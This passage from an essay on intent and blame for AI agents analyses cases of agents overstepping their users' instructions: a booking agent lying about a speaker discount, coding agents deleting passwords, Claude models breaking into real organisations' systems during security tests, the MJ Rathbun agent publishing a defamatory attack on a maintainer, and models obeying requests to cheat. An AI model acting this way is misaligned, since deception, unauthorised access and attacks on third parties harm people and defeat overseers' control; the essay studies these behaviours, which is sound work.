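The 7.10 flight the software chose clashed with Mara's dinner, but so would any flight that got her to the conference in time. Her plans already conflicted when she typed the instruction, so the software's choice did not create the conflict.

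The tests also give nearly the same results for the airline's terms, since nobody can buy the ticket without accepting them. The results differ only when a term conflicts with something Mara intends. For example, if the fare allows no changes and she means to decide in Lisbon whether to stay an extra day, the ticket doesn't fit her plans, but a reasonable assistant who hadn't heard about the extra day would have bought it.

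Cancelling the dinner fails the means-end test because it is a consequence of Mara's trip to Lisbon and does nothing to bring the trip about. But Mara might well be annoyed with an assistant who left her friends waiting at the table, so the test can be too strict. The fit test gives no clear answer. Cancelling conflicts with her plan to have dinner, but she can't carry out that plan anyway once she is flying to Lisbon. She might have wanted to move the dinner to another day or ring her friends herself. The result of the authority test depends on how she and her assistant usually deal with such clashes. Mara could easily have foreseen that she would miss the dinner, but whether she should have expected the software to write to her friends depends on what it had done with her email before.

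The false claim passes the means-end test, because the discount kept the trip under 900 euros. The fit test is harder to apply, because a dislike of lying is not a plan and some people have no settled policy about lying. But Mara intends to spend several days among people who now expect her to give a talk, and the lie interferes with that plan. On the earlier figures, registering her honestly would have brought the trip to 940 euros, which is over her limit. So if she also intends to be honest, neither way of registering fits her plans, and the software should have checked with her. Andrew Lee, the founder of the AI agent product Tasklet, told CBS News that problems can arise when a user's prompt gives an AI agent conflicting instructions. Mara's instruction seemed consistent until the software found the price.

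The lie fails the authority test more clearly than the foresight test, because no reasonable assistant would take a budget as permission to deceive. Mara may not have foreseen that the software would pose as a speaker, but she might have foreseen that it would exaggerate.

A sponsorship may be a good way to get into Davos, so it passes the means-end test. It fails the fit test because Heyneman couldn't pay for it, and Bratman's strong consistency requires a plan that the person believes he could carry out. It fails the authority test for the same reason as the $12,000 espresso machine. Heyneman might have foreseen that somebody in Davos would ask him for money, but that is very different from foreseeing that he would become a corporate sponsor.

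The foresight test is the least useful of the four as a guide to intent. People can foresee what they don't intend, as Strategic Bomber does, and Mara can intend to take whichever flight the software finds without foreseeing that it will be the 7.10. Still, what she foresaw is often good evidence of what she intended, and it matters for blame.

Choosing between the fit test and the authority test is harder. Suppose a rich user gave Heyneman's instruction and would hardly notice spending 24,000 francs. The sponsorship conflicts with none of his plans, so it passes the fit test, although the same step on the same instruction failed for Heyneman. Under the authority test, the result is the same for both men unless the software had information about the money. That seems right for judging how well the software did its job, but if the question is what each man intended, it is less strange for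 the answer to depend on facts about him.

A step can pass the fit test by luck. Suppose Mara has privately decided to take her sister to Lisbon, and the software books two seats by mistake. The second seat fits her plan, but nothing she told the software led to it. The executor view therefore also requires that her intention guide the step.

### Why serving the goal is not enough

The means-end test is useful because an observer can often apply it from a record of what the software did. However, it counts the lie and the sponsorship as within the user's intent, and it would count much worse acts too. Paying for Mara's flight with a stranger's stolen card would get her to Lisbon and keep her own spending well under 900 euros. By the means-end test alone, the theft would fit her intent better than the honest booking, because it serves her goal more fully.

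More capable AI agents are more likely to take steps the user didn't intend, because they can find more ways to reach the same goal. Some steps help with almost any goal, such as getting more money, getting into more accounts or avoiding being switched off. If a robot sent for coffee prevents people from switching it off so that it can finish the errand, the person who sent it did not intend to lose control of it.

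Ordinary tasks produce the same pattern. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that write software and manage files on a programmer's computer. In one scenario, the user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one looks old but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords. The deletion has a link to the request because it makes the folder tidier. Qu and colleagues call such steps reasonable in light of the goal but never sanctioned by the user. The deletion fails the fit test because the user presumably intends to keep the live system running.

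In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four higher-stakes incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems without permission during security tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. The exercises prescribed no particular method, as Anthropic had explained in July. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but because of a mistake in the set-up they did. None of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise.

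Anthropic found that the models never pursued any goal beyond their assigned exercises, and that in some cases they tried to stop the task. It still judged their conduct reckless and their reasoning biased towards treating real systems as part of the exercise. The testers had set the goal and left the method open, but they did not want the models to break into outside companies. The break-ins therefore fell outside the testers' intent even though the models were pursuing the assigned goal.

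One of these incidents raises a further problem for the means-end test. The model confused its fictional target with a real company of almost the same name. Breaking into that company could not have helped, because the information the model was looking for was not there. But a useless step can still be part of a plan. If I walk to a shop for milk and find it shut, I still walked there as part of my plan to get milk. To be usable, the test has to be based on whether a step seemed to help, and its result then depends on the software's mistakes.

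Anthropic's researchers replayed that incident with changes to the model's input. In the unmodified version, the model went on to act against the company's system about 69 per cent of the time. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to about 23 per cent, and most of those cases involved only reading pages or data. A firmer note from the operator lowered it to zero. When the researchers asked the model whether it was authorised, it answered yes three times in four. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company, it acknowledged every time that it had none. The model could apply something like the authority test when asked the right question, but it hardly ever did so unprompted.

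### Yao's sorting rule

Yao proposes a way for courts to handle such cases that keeps the means-end link but adds other questions. It starts from three types of interaction between people and AI systems:

- In *pure tool use*, a person controls each step and decides what to do with each result, as with a calculator or a search engine.
- In *collaborative planning*, the person and the software divide the planning. Usually the person sets the goal and the software works out the method, as in the Davos case. It can also be the other way round, as in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.
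- In *autonomous drift*, the software changes its goals or its course without checking with the user. Yao's example, which draws on lawsuits against the company Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that drifts over many conversations into encouraging a vulnerable user to harm themselves.

The types describe how the software's steps relate to the user's plan, regardless of what the software is like inside. A single incident can move from one type to another. For example, an AI agent with permission to blog about its coding work is engaged in collaborative planning, but it begins to drift if it writes a personal attack on someone who rejected its code.

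To sort a harmful step, a court would ask four questions that it can check against a log of the interaction:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or uses of tools connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Did the step fall within the software's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? A step does this if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or lies outside the user's ordinary environment.

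If there is a goal and a chain linking the step to it, the step belongs to collaborative planning even if nobody authorised it. Yao would then ask how far the user controlled the method, as courts do with independent contractors. If there is no chain, or the software has adopted a new final aim, the step is drift. Yao treats drift like an employee's frolic, so the user is no longer responsible for it and the developer may be liable for a defective design. The fourth question determines whether the software should have stopped to ask, and doesn't affect the classification.

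Under this rule, the Davos sponsorship is collaborative planning, provided the log shows that the software chose it to get Heyneman into the event. Yao nevertheless concludes that a general request for speaking access or meetings should not authorise a five-figure commitment. Heyneman may have endorsed the goal, but he and the software never shared a plan for reaching it that included the sponsorship. His liability would depend on whether he controlled or knowingly approved the method. The product's developer, supplier or deployer might be liable for letting the software negotiate without spending caps, narrower authority or a requirement to confirm large commitments. Heyneman might share the fault if he had knowingly given it blanket authority to make contracts or payments.

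This verdict seems right, but Yao's reason for it is too broad. Yao contrasts a shared plan with a route that the software selected and never presented to the user. Mara's software never presented the 7.10 flight to her either, so if that were decisive, the flight would fall outside her intent along with the false claim. The difference has to come from the size of the commitment and its conflict with the rest of Heyneman's plans, which the fit test is used to assess.

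As written, the high-risk boundary doesn't separate the cases. A flight booking has legal consequences and may be irreversible, and the message to Mara's friends affects third parties. All four Lisbon steps would need confirmation, unless courts read the boundary as covering only consequences of some importance. No means-end chain connects cancelling the dinner to getting to Lisbon, so the rule also appears to classify a fairly considerate message as autonomous drift, alongside the chatbot. Yao designed the rule for harmful steps and for allocating liability, so it may be unfair to expect it to settle what Mara intended. But a court would still need a category for steps that deal with a plan's side effects without advancing the plan.

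The rule also relies on logs to show why the software acted, and Anthropic's assessment gives a reason for caution about this. In July the company said that its models seemed to attack real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims from the models' stated reasoning alone. An AI agent's log can likewise contain a chain of subgoals that doesn't reflect what produced the step. Yao would hold gaps in the log against a developer who tampered with it or failed to keep it, but that doesn't help if the log is complete and the software's explanation in it is wrong.

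### Whether leaving the method open makes the software a contractor

Yao's comparison with an independent contractor rests on Heyneman having specified only a result. On this account, the user's plan includes only the desired outcome, and the software largely determines how to achieve it.

On Bratman's theory, ordinary plans leave some of the means open. A traveller can plan to fly home on Sunday without having decided how to get to the airport, and if he then takes a cab, the ride is still his own action. So the fact that a user left the method open doesn't show that the method falls outside her intent.

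Yao could reply that the traveller fills the gap himself, whereas Heyneman's software filled it for him. That difference is real, but employees, not only contractors, fill gaps for others. The assistant who chose FedEx was an employee whose boss had left the choice of carrier entirely to him. The boss still had the right to choose the carrier, which is what matters under the control test.

The test also addresses a different question, since courts developed it to decide who pays when a worker injures someone or floods a flat, not whether a signature counts as the client's. Anghel presumably had little control over how her lawyer negotiated, but his signature still bound her. The Davos dispute is about a commitment made in someone's name, so it is more like her settlement than a flooded flat.

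Yao's comparison is partly right, though. A planner can safely leave a plan partial because he comes back to it. The traveller didn't have to rule out helicopters on Thursday because he knew he would be there to reconsider if a helicopter was the only transport left on Sunday. Someone who hands a partial plan to software and goes to sleep gives up this chance. Heyneman's plan may have left no more open than the traveller's, but nobody was there to notice when the options became extravagant.

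### Permissions and confirmation prompts

A confirmation prompt lets the user review a step the agent has chosen. Yao would require one before any high-risk step, with a description of what the software is about to do. Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials of four coding products and found that OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped least. It did so in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 per cent for the three more permissive products. The same model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the product.

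Standing instructions also change what AI agents do. Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each task, differing only in whether they included a statement of what the user consented to. In the paired scenarios, the coding agent Claude Code never overstepped with the statement, but did so at a rate of 17.1 per cent without it. The users' intent was the same in both versions. They wanted the same folder tidied and had the same need for their passwords. Omitting the statement made the agent worse at recognising the users' limits but did not change those limits.

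The wording of a request has a similar effect. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, studied AI agents with access to private data, such as a banking assistant that is asked for a balance and also fetches the customer's past transactions. They tested seven models on precise, moderate and vague versions of each request. The models hardly ever fetched more than they needed when requests were precise, but used about 2.7 times as many tools as the task required when requests were vague.

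Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if leaving out a needed step were much worse than adding an unneeded one. Let *θ* be the probability that a step is needed, *c*⁻ the cost of wrongly leaving it out and *c*⁺ the cost of wrongly including it. Including the step has an expected cost of (1 − *θ*)*c*⁺, and leaving it out has an expected cost of *θc*⁻. It is therefore better to include the step whenever

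*θ* > *c*⁺ / (*c*⁻ + *c*⁺).

If leaving out a needed step is nine times as bad as adding a useless one, the software should include any step with more than a 10 per cent chance of being needed. A vague request makes more steps seem possibly relevant, so more of them pass this threshold. Zhang and colleagues offer this calculation as a way to organise their findings and don't claim that the models perform it.

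The formula leaves out the cost of a necessary step. That is fair for looking up a bank balance, but not for the sponsorship, which Heyneman couldn't have afforded even if it had been the only way into Davos.

Whether a vague request also widens the user's intent is less clear. Zhang and colleagues count as authorised only what the user's literal words require. They treat what the user would want and what a company's policies permit as separate questions. They designed the vague version of each request to need the same tools as the precise one. But someone who asks a bank's assistant how her money is doing may want more than a balance. Human judges considered most of the extra steps unwanted or neutral, especially when the request was precise, but welcomed some.

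A blanket permission shows only that the user is willing to accept a wide range of steps, not that she intends them. Suppose Mara had typed "do whatever it takes to get me there". An assistant could reasonably read this as permission to pay for a taxi at four in the morning, so it widens the assistant's authority and gives Mara more reason to expect surprises. But she still intends to pay the rent, and a step that emptied her account would conflict with that intention just as much as before. Yao makes a similar point about liability. A user who knowingly switches an AI agent to autonomous mode may bear more of the fault, but permission to send replies does not include permission to make up damaging claims about someone.

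Technical access is even weaker evidence of intent. Mara's software needed her card to buy the flight and could also have used it for unrelated purchases. Yao's third question groups permissions with capabilities, but a user often has to grant broad access to get a narrow task done.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an AI agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions. Its tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the actions that an automated reviewer referred to them. A third wrote rules beforehand for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

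People who stated their intent in advance as standing rules stopped only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, while those who judged every action stopped about 60 per cent. The rules themselves were rarely the cause. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

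Yan distinguishes whether the task called for an action from whether the person wanted it. Nearly everyone who was asked let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, although the task didn't include a call. Someone who reads the agent's proposal to buy a $25 lounge pass and clicks "allow" has decided to buy the pass. The purchase was outside her original request, but it becomes part of her plan when she approves it. Participants in the study may have approved actions more readily than they would in real life, since the money and messages were not their own.

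A person's approval covers only what the request described. If Heyneman's software had asked him to confirm a "partnership package" without mentioning a price, his approval would not have made the 24,000-franc price part of his plan. A person who clicks through her fortieth prompt of the day without reading it has approved it only in a weak sense. Under Yan's rules, a user who chooses "ask" for spending keeps those decisions for herself, so an AI agent that spends money without asking acts outside her intent, even if she would have agreed.

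AI agents can also become less likely to follow an instruction as they work. In one of Anthropic's replays, the model stopped immediately 90 per cent of the time when a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task came just before its next step, but 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Yan mentions a safety researcher who had told an AI agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete messages from her inbox and continue after she told it to stop. Her instructions did not prevent the deletions, but they plainly showed that she did not intend them.

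### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement about Davos is over facts. It would help to know exactly what Heyneman typed, whether he set a spending limit, what powers he gave the software, whether it showed him the terms before accepting them, and what else he was planning. His statement that he couldn't pay is some evidence, but people who regret a bargain say the same. A bank balance or a message from the week before would be better evidence, because the outcome couldn't have influenced either one.

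Suppose all this came to light and Heyneman had set aside 30,000 francs for a sponsorship without telling the software. The agreement would then pass the fit test but probably still fail the authority test. No further fact about that night would settle which test to use, because the tests are for different questions. The fit test is better for judging whether the sponsorship carried out his plan. The authority test concerns what someone acting for him was entitled to conclude, which matters more to whether the organisers could hold him to the agreement.

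A defender of the tool view can accept both results and still insist that Heyneman agreed to the sponsorship unintentionally, just as the naval officer unintentionally sank the ship. That disagreement is about whether agreeing was Heyneman's own act, and findings about his intent cannot settle it.

For some steps, the user may have had no intent to discover. Yan asked people before the simulated day how they wanted the agent to handle certain actions, and what happened later matched their answers only about three quarters of the time, even in the group that decided on every action. People often make up their minds about a step when they see it. Mara's dinner may be an example. If she had never considered whether she would rather cancel, postpone or ring her friends, even a complete record of her plans that night would not show whether cancelling was what she intended.

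## Who is to blame when an AI agent does harm unasked

The Davos sponsorship mainly caused trouble for Heyneman himself, but in February 2026 an AI agent harmed a man who had never used it. Scott Shambaugh, who describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, is one of the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, submitted a change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it because Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to be involved in every contribution. He had also set the task aside for beginners to learn on.

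The AI agent then researched Shambaugh online and published an article of about 1,100 words on its blog, accusing him of prejudice. It speculated that he felt threatened and was protecting "his little fiefdom", and presented invented details as facts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates this to 11 February. According to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026), the AI agent also posted a link to the article under the rejected code, and later published an apology for having "crossed a line". About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the AI agent's side.

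### What the user did

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's user came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The user had set up the agent with OpenClaw, free software that people can run on their own computers. The agent's task was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. It also had instructions to schedule its own work and blog often, so that the user could read the blog instead of getting messages.

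Shambaugh reproduces much of the user's statement. Most of the user's messages to the AI agent were a few words long, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent mentioned that someone had commented on its code, the user usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The user denies having ordered the article or having read it before publication. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the user seems to have left out a "not", since the lines before and after it are denials. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the user told it to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the article appeared, and the user has not explained why.

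OpenClaw takes an AI agent's personality from a text file called SOUL.md. In this case, the file described the AI agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and not stand down when it was right. Its "Only Real Rule" was not to be an asshole and not to leak private information, followed by the words "everything else is fair game". The file contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training, and it didn't mention attacking anyone. The AI agent could also edit the file, and the user doesn't know when the line about not standing down was added.

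Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the AI agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the user ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. Public records show the agent was active day and night for 59 hours, and Shambaugh found that it published the article eight hours in. It also did its research and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have by hand. It apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the user had been trying to stir up trouble.

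This evidence supports the claim that software wrote the article more strongly than the claim that nobody asked for it. The user could have sent an instruction at any time during the 59 hours, and outsiders have no record of the messages. The user also has a motive to play down their part.

### The article, the set-up and the six days

The user might be to blame for three things: attacking Shambaugh, setting up an AI agent that might attack someone, and leaving it running afterwards. Only the first requires the article to be the user's act.

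If the user ordered the article, the user attacked Shambaugh and used software to do it. The same is true if the user saw a draft and approved it, since approving a step makes it part of the user's plan. But if the AI agent acted without direction, it is hard to say that the user intended the article. The article passes the means-end test, because shaming the person who rejected the code might have helped to get the code accepted. It does less well on the authority test. A human assistant with the same instructions might reasonably have written a blunt reply, especially after being told "respond how you want". But he could hardly have concluded that he should invent facts about a volunteer, when the one real rule was not to be an asshole.

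On the tool view, the article could still be something the user did unintentionally, as the naval officer sank the ship. How much blame the user deserves would then depend on how careless they had been in setting up and supervising the software, and it would depend on the same thing if the article were the AI agent's own act. So if the user didn't order the article, choosing between the tool view and the separate actor view makes little difference to how much they are to blame.

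Whether the attack was the user's act may affect what the user should apologise for. In *Moral Luck* (1981), the philosopher Bernard Williams discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Because he ran the child over, we expect him to feel differently about the death than a bystander would, and we would think less of him if he didn't. The user wrote to Shambaugh, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Here the user apologises as a bystander might, which is evasive if the user attacked Shambaugh unintentionally. If the attack was the AI agent's act, the user was right not to apologise for attacking him, though the "if" in the apology is still hard to defend.

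On any view, the user was responsible for the set-up. They let the AI agent publish whatever it wrote, told it not to ask before replying to people, and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. These decisions look worse because the user had thought about what could go wrong, but had mostly protected themselves. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected their personal data.

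How much blame the user deserves depends on what they could have foreseen. Shambaugh thinks that if the user wrote the combative lines in SOUL.md, the article was a predictable result of negligence or apathy. He also says he knew of no earlier case of this kind, which counts in the user's favor. But as with the paraffin lamp in Edinburgh, the user may be to blame even if the exact form of the harm was unforeseeable. Few people would have predicted a long article about a volunteer's insecurities, but it was easy to predict that an AI agent with these instructions would be unpleasant to someone in public. If the AI agent added the combative lines itself, the user's fault was not checking a file it could rewrite.

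Blame for the set-up also extends to more people than blame for the article. By Shambaugh's account, hundreds of thousands of personal computers had received the software. If other people gave their AI agents equally combative files and never checked what the agents did, they were just as careless, and were lucky that their agents didn't attack anyone. We are unlikely to feel as angry with them. That could mean that luck affects how much blame people deserve, or that our anger is a poor guide to how much they deserve.

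The user had the least excuse for leaving the AI agent running during the six days, because by then it had reported the bad reception and the story had spread widely. The user could have switched it off at any time, which is more control than a boss has over an employee. A comment posted from the AI agent's own account argued instead that a boss has more control, because a boss can correct, retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while a user can do little more than add a note to the prompt. The user risked other people's reputations but may not have caused further harm, since the AI agent attacked nobody else during those days, as far as anyone knows.

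Someone who leaves a libel on display can become one of its publishers. In *Byrne v Deane* (1937), a mocking verse about a member appeared on the wall of an English golf club. The Court of Appeal held that the verse was not defamatory, but two of the three judges thought the club's owners had taken part in publishing it by leaving it there. On this reasoning, a user who discovers such an article and leaves it online has published it from then on, whoever wrote it. The article eventually came down, but The Register could not establish who removed it.

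Whether the user directed the attack matters a great deal for blame, because ordering an attack on a stranger's character is malicious, while failing to supervise software is careless. Shambaugh thinks the question matters less than people suppose, because either way it is now easy to harass someone with software that is hard to trace, and that is right about the danger. By Shambaugh's odds, there is a one in four chance that a human ordered, approved or wrote the article. That would not be enough to prove it in an ordinary civil case, where the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. A claim that the user was careless would not require that proof, and under California's AB 316 the user could not defend against it by saying that the AI agent acted autonomously.

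The case therefore leaves a smaller responsibility gap than it first seems to, because there is a person to blame for what came before and after the article. But the article reads like a spiteful attack on Shambaugh, and blame for carelessness does not seem to match that. If the AI agent acted without direction, nobody acted out of spite, unless software is capable of spite.

It is also hard to blame someone nobody can find. GitHub, the website where the AI agent submitted its code, told The Register that people may set up accounts for software if they take responsibility for what those accounts do. GitHub doesn't specify whether these people must have a working public email address or answer complaints. Shambaugh compares this with the case of the news site Ars Technica, which covered his story and published quotations from him that an AI system had made up. The site admitted the mistake,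 and the reporter apologised under his own name. Nobody suggested blaming the AI system instead, since the reporter had put the quotations into his article. With MJ Rathbun, nobody seems to have checked the software's output before it became public, and the one person who could have done so had made sure that nobody could question them.

### Experiments on delegating dishonesty

Rathbun's user may have just wanted to save time. Other people may have a worse reason for leaving the details to someone else. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), the economists John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber had people either share money with a stranger themselves or hire someone else to decide for them. The strangers got much less when a hired person decided, often almost nothing. People didn't have to tell the person they hired to be selfish, because they could choose someone who had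 been selfish before.

Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012) tested who gets blamed when someone delegates an unfair choice. In groups of four, the first player could choose an equal division, choose one that favoured the first two players at the expense of the other two, or let the second player choose. The losers could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. When the second player made the unfair choice, the losers mostly punished that player, and the first player largely escaped punishment. Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl ran a similar laboratory experiment with machines in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022). Their results suggest that people escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

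Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied whether the way people give instructions affects how much they cheat. They showed each participant ten die rolls and paid one cent for each point reported, so participants could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Reporting the true rolls earned 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

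In the first study, Köbis and colleagues assigned 597 people at random to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others left the reporting to a simple program and controlled it in different ways:

- The second group wrote rules, specifying what number the program should report for each possible roll.
- The third group chose one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from. In one set all the reports were honest, in another some were too high, and in the last they were all sixes.
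- The fourth group set a goal by turning a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95 per cent of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who wrote rules, 50 per cent of those who chose examples and 15 per cent of those who set a goal. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were very similar.

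The figure for the dial needs careful interpretation because Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest only if they chose full accuracy, so someone who moved the dial by one position counted as a partial cheat. The stakes were also tiny. Still, people were assigned to groups at random and the payments were the same, so the differences between groups in the first study must come from how people gave their instructions.

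Köbis and colleagues explain the results by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit does not. But even the people who wrote rules cheated more than those who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected. In the second study, about half the participants chose to delegate, whichever method they would have to use. If people were looking for a way to cheat without admitting it to themselves, more of them should have chosen to delegate when they would be using the dial.

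The third study comes closer to real use because people usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for a human and for an AI model. The writers themselves classified about a quarter of the instructions as asking for at least some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked the AI to cheat more than the human. Some only hinted at it. One participant, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), asked for whatever seemed right but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

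The AI models obeyed requests to cheat more often than people did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them to comply, but many reported honestly even when the instructions asked for full cheating. Three of the four AI models cheated as requested 98 per cent of the time, and the fourth did so 79 per cent of the time. In another study, participants declared earnings on which they owed a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. The models obeyed about 60 per cent of the requests for full cheating in that task. Across the two tasks, people obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of such requests.

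These models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. The difference between people and machines still matters for blame. A dishonest employer has to find an employee who will go along with him, and the employee may refuse or tell someone. If software nearly always obeys, the person who makes the request is the last one who might hold back, and is therefore more clearly responsible for the outcome than someone who asks a human being.

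Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on three of the four models. The most effective warning was a sentence at the end of the user's own instructions that flatly prohibited misreporting the rolls. A user who doesn't want her AI agent to lie can therefore make lying less likely by adding one sentence. If she has considered that the agent might lie and leaves the sentence out, that is some evidence about what she wants.

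### Keeping the goal vague in order not to know

Suppose someone keeps her instructions vague because she would rather not know how her AI agent gets results. She may have the same intent as a person who gives explicit orders but leave less evidence of it, or she may intend less. These two kinds of vagueness call for different answers about blame.

A hint is an indirect instruction. According to tradition, Henry II of England asked whether no one would rid him of a troublesome priest, and four of his knights went to Canterbury and killed Archbishop Thomas Becket. If Henry expected his knights to take this as a request to kill Becket, he intended the death as much as if he had ordered it outright. If he was only venting his anger, he did not intend it, even though his words were the same. So a hint makes intent harder to prove, but no weaker. The participant who would not be "too sad" may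 have been hinting or joking.

Turning the dial to "maximize profit" is similar. The participants knew that their pay depended on the reported numbers, so false reports were the only way to earn more than the true rolls were worth. Every way of carrying out their plan involved misreporting at least one roll, even though they did not decide which, just as Mara did not choose the 7.10 flight. Mara's instruction was different because, as far as she knew, there were honest ways to get to Lisbon for under 900 euros.

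Often the user thinks an honest method will probably work but has decided to accept a dishonest one if it doesn't. This is a conditional intention. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), a man took part in stealing cars at gunpoint, and his accomplice said he would have used the gun if a driver had resisted. The crime required an intent to kill or seriously injure, and the Supreme Court held that an intent to do so if necessary was enough. Likewise, a user who has decided "get the discount, by lying if you have to" intends the lie if it turns out to be needed, even if she types only "get the discount."

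A conditional intention requires a decision, so Strategic Bomber's willingness to bomb the school is not enough. If someone never considered a lie but would have shrugged if asked about it, her attitude may be unattractive, but she has not made a conditional decision.

Under the separate doctrine of *wilful blindness*, a court can treat a person as knowing something that he took care not to learn. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. He said that he had seen the compartment but didn't know what was in it. The appeals court upheld his conviction for *knowingly* bringing in the drug. It reasoned that he could be guilty if he was aware of a high probability that the drug was there and deliberately avoided learning the truth.

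In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court set out two requirements for willful blindness. The person must believe that a fact is highly probable, and he must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The Court distinguished willful blindness from negligence and from recklessness, where someone merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk.

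Rathbun's user took a deliberate step of this kind by telling the AI agent not to ask before replying. But nothing published so far shows that the user thought an attack on someone was highly probable. The blog is evidence against wilful blindness, because the user set it up to read what the agent was doing. So before the article appeared, the user was probably careless or at worst reckless. Mara was not wilfully blind when she went to bed either. She would have come much closer if she had seen her agent bluff on earlier trips and then turned off its activity log to avoid seeing it happen again.

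Even when the doctrine of willful blindness applies, it only satisfies a requirement of knowledge. Jewell's crime required him to know about the drug but not to want it there. If an offence requires a purpose to deceive, a user who avoided learning that her AI agent was lying may still have lacked that purpose. The doctrine also doesn't show that she told the lie. It puts her in a position like that of the man at the pump after he has learned about the poison.

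Philosophers also disagree about whether a wilfully blind person is always as much to blame as one who knows. A defence lawyer may avoid asking her client whether he is guilty so that she can represent him without misleading the court, and few people would blame her as they would blame Jewell. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), Alexander Sarch argues that wilful ignorance should count as knowledge only if the failure to find out was blameworthy enough. By this test, a user who skips an AI agent's log because it is 400 pages long has a better excuse than one who skips it because she is fairly sure what is in it.

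A person who keeps a goal vague to avoid knowing the method does know less than someone who gives explicit orders, and doesn't just leave less evidence. But she may still intend to get the result by any method. We can also blame her for choosing not to know, whether or not we count the AI agent's lie as hers.

### How observers divide the blame

Other people may well treat a user who gave vague instructions more leniently. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with participants from Britain and the United States. They read a short story in which an AI system made money by hacking into bank accounts, then rated how far each party had caused the losses and how much it was to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

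In the second study, with just over fifty people in each group, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the user decided. When the user told the AI system to make money by hacking banks, participants rated the user's blame at 87 on average and the system's at 47. When the user only told it to make money and the system chose the hacking, the user's score fell to 50 and the system's rose to 74. In a third version, the user did not set the goal either; the system decided for itself to seek influence and concluded that it needed money. The scores hardly changed from the second version.

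Participants can disagree widely about how much the user is to blame and still give an average score of about 50. The first study had 50 participants and used the version where the user sets only the goal. The user's average score for blame was 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 35, so many participants must have given scores well above or below the average. They may have been as divided as philosophers are about what an innocent request makes a person responsible for.

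Carro and Lagnado also tested a version with the roles reversed, in which an AI system told a human to make money and the human decided to hack the banks. Participants gave this human a blame score of about 94, compared with 74 for the AI system that had made the same choice. They also blamed the party that gave the vague instruction about twice as much when it was a human as when it was an AI system. People apparently hold humans to a higher standard than AI systems, though they are willing to blame both.

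Two further studies show how easily the user's share of the blame can change. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the safety tests, participants blamed the user less but rated the AI system about the same. In this version the user had also left the system unsupervised, which might have been expected to increase the user's blame. In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame for the vague instruction fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing.

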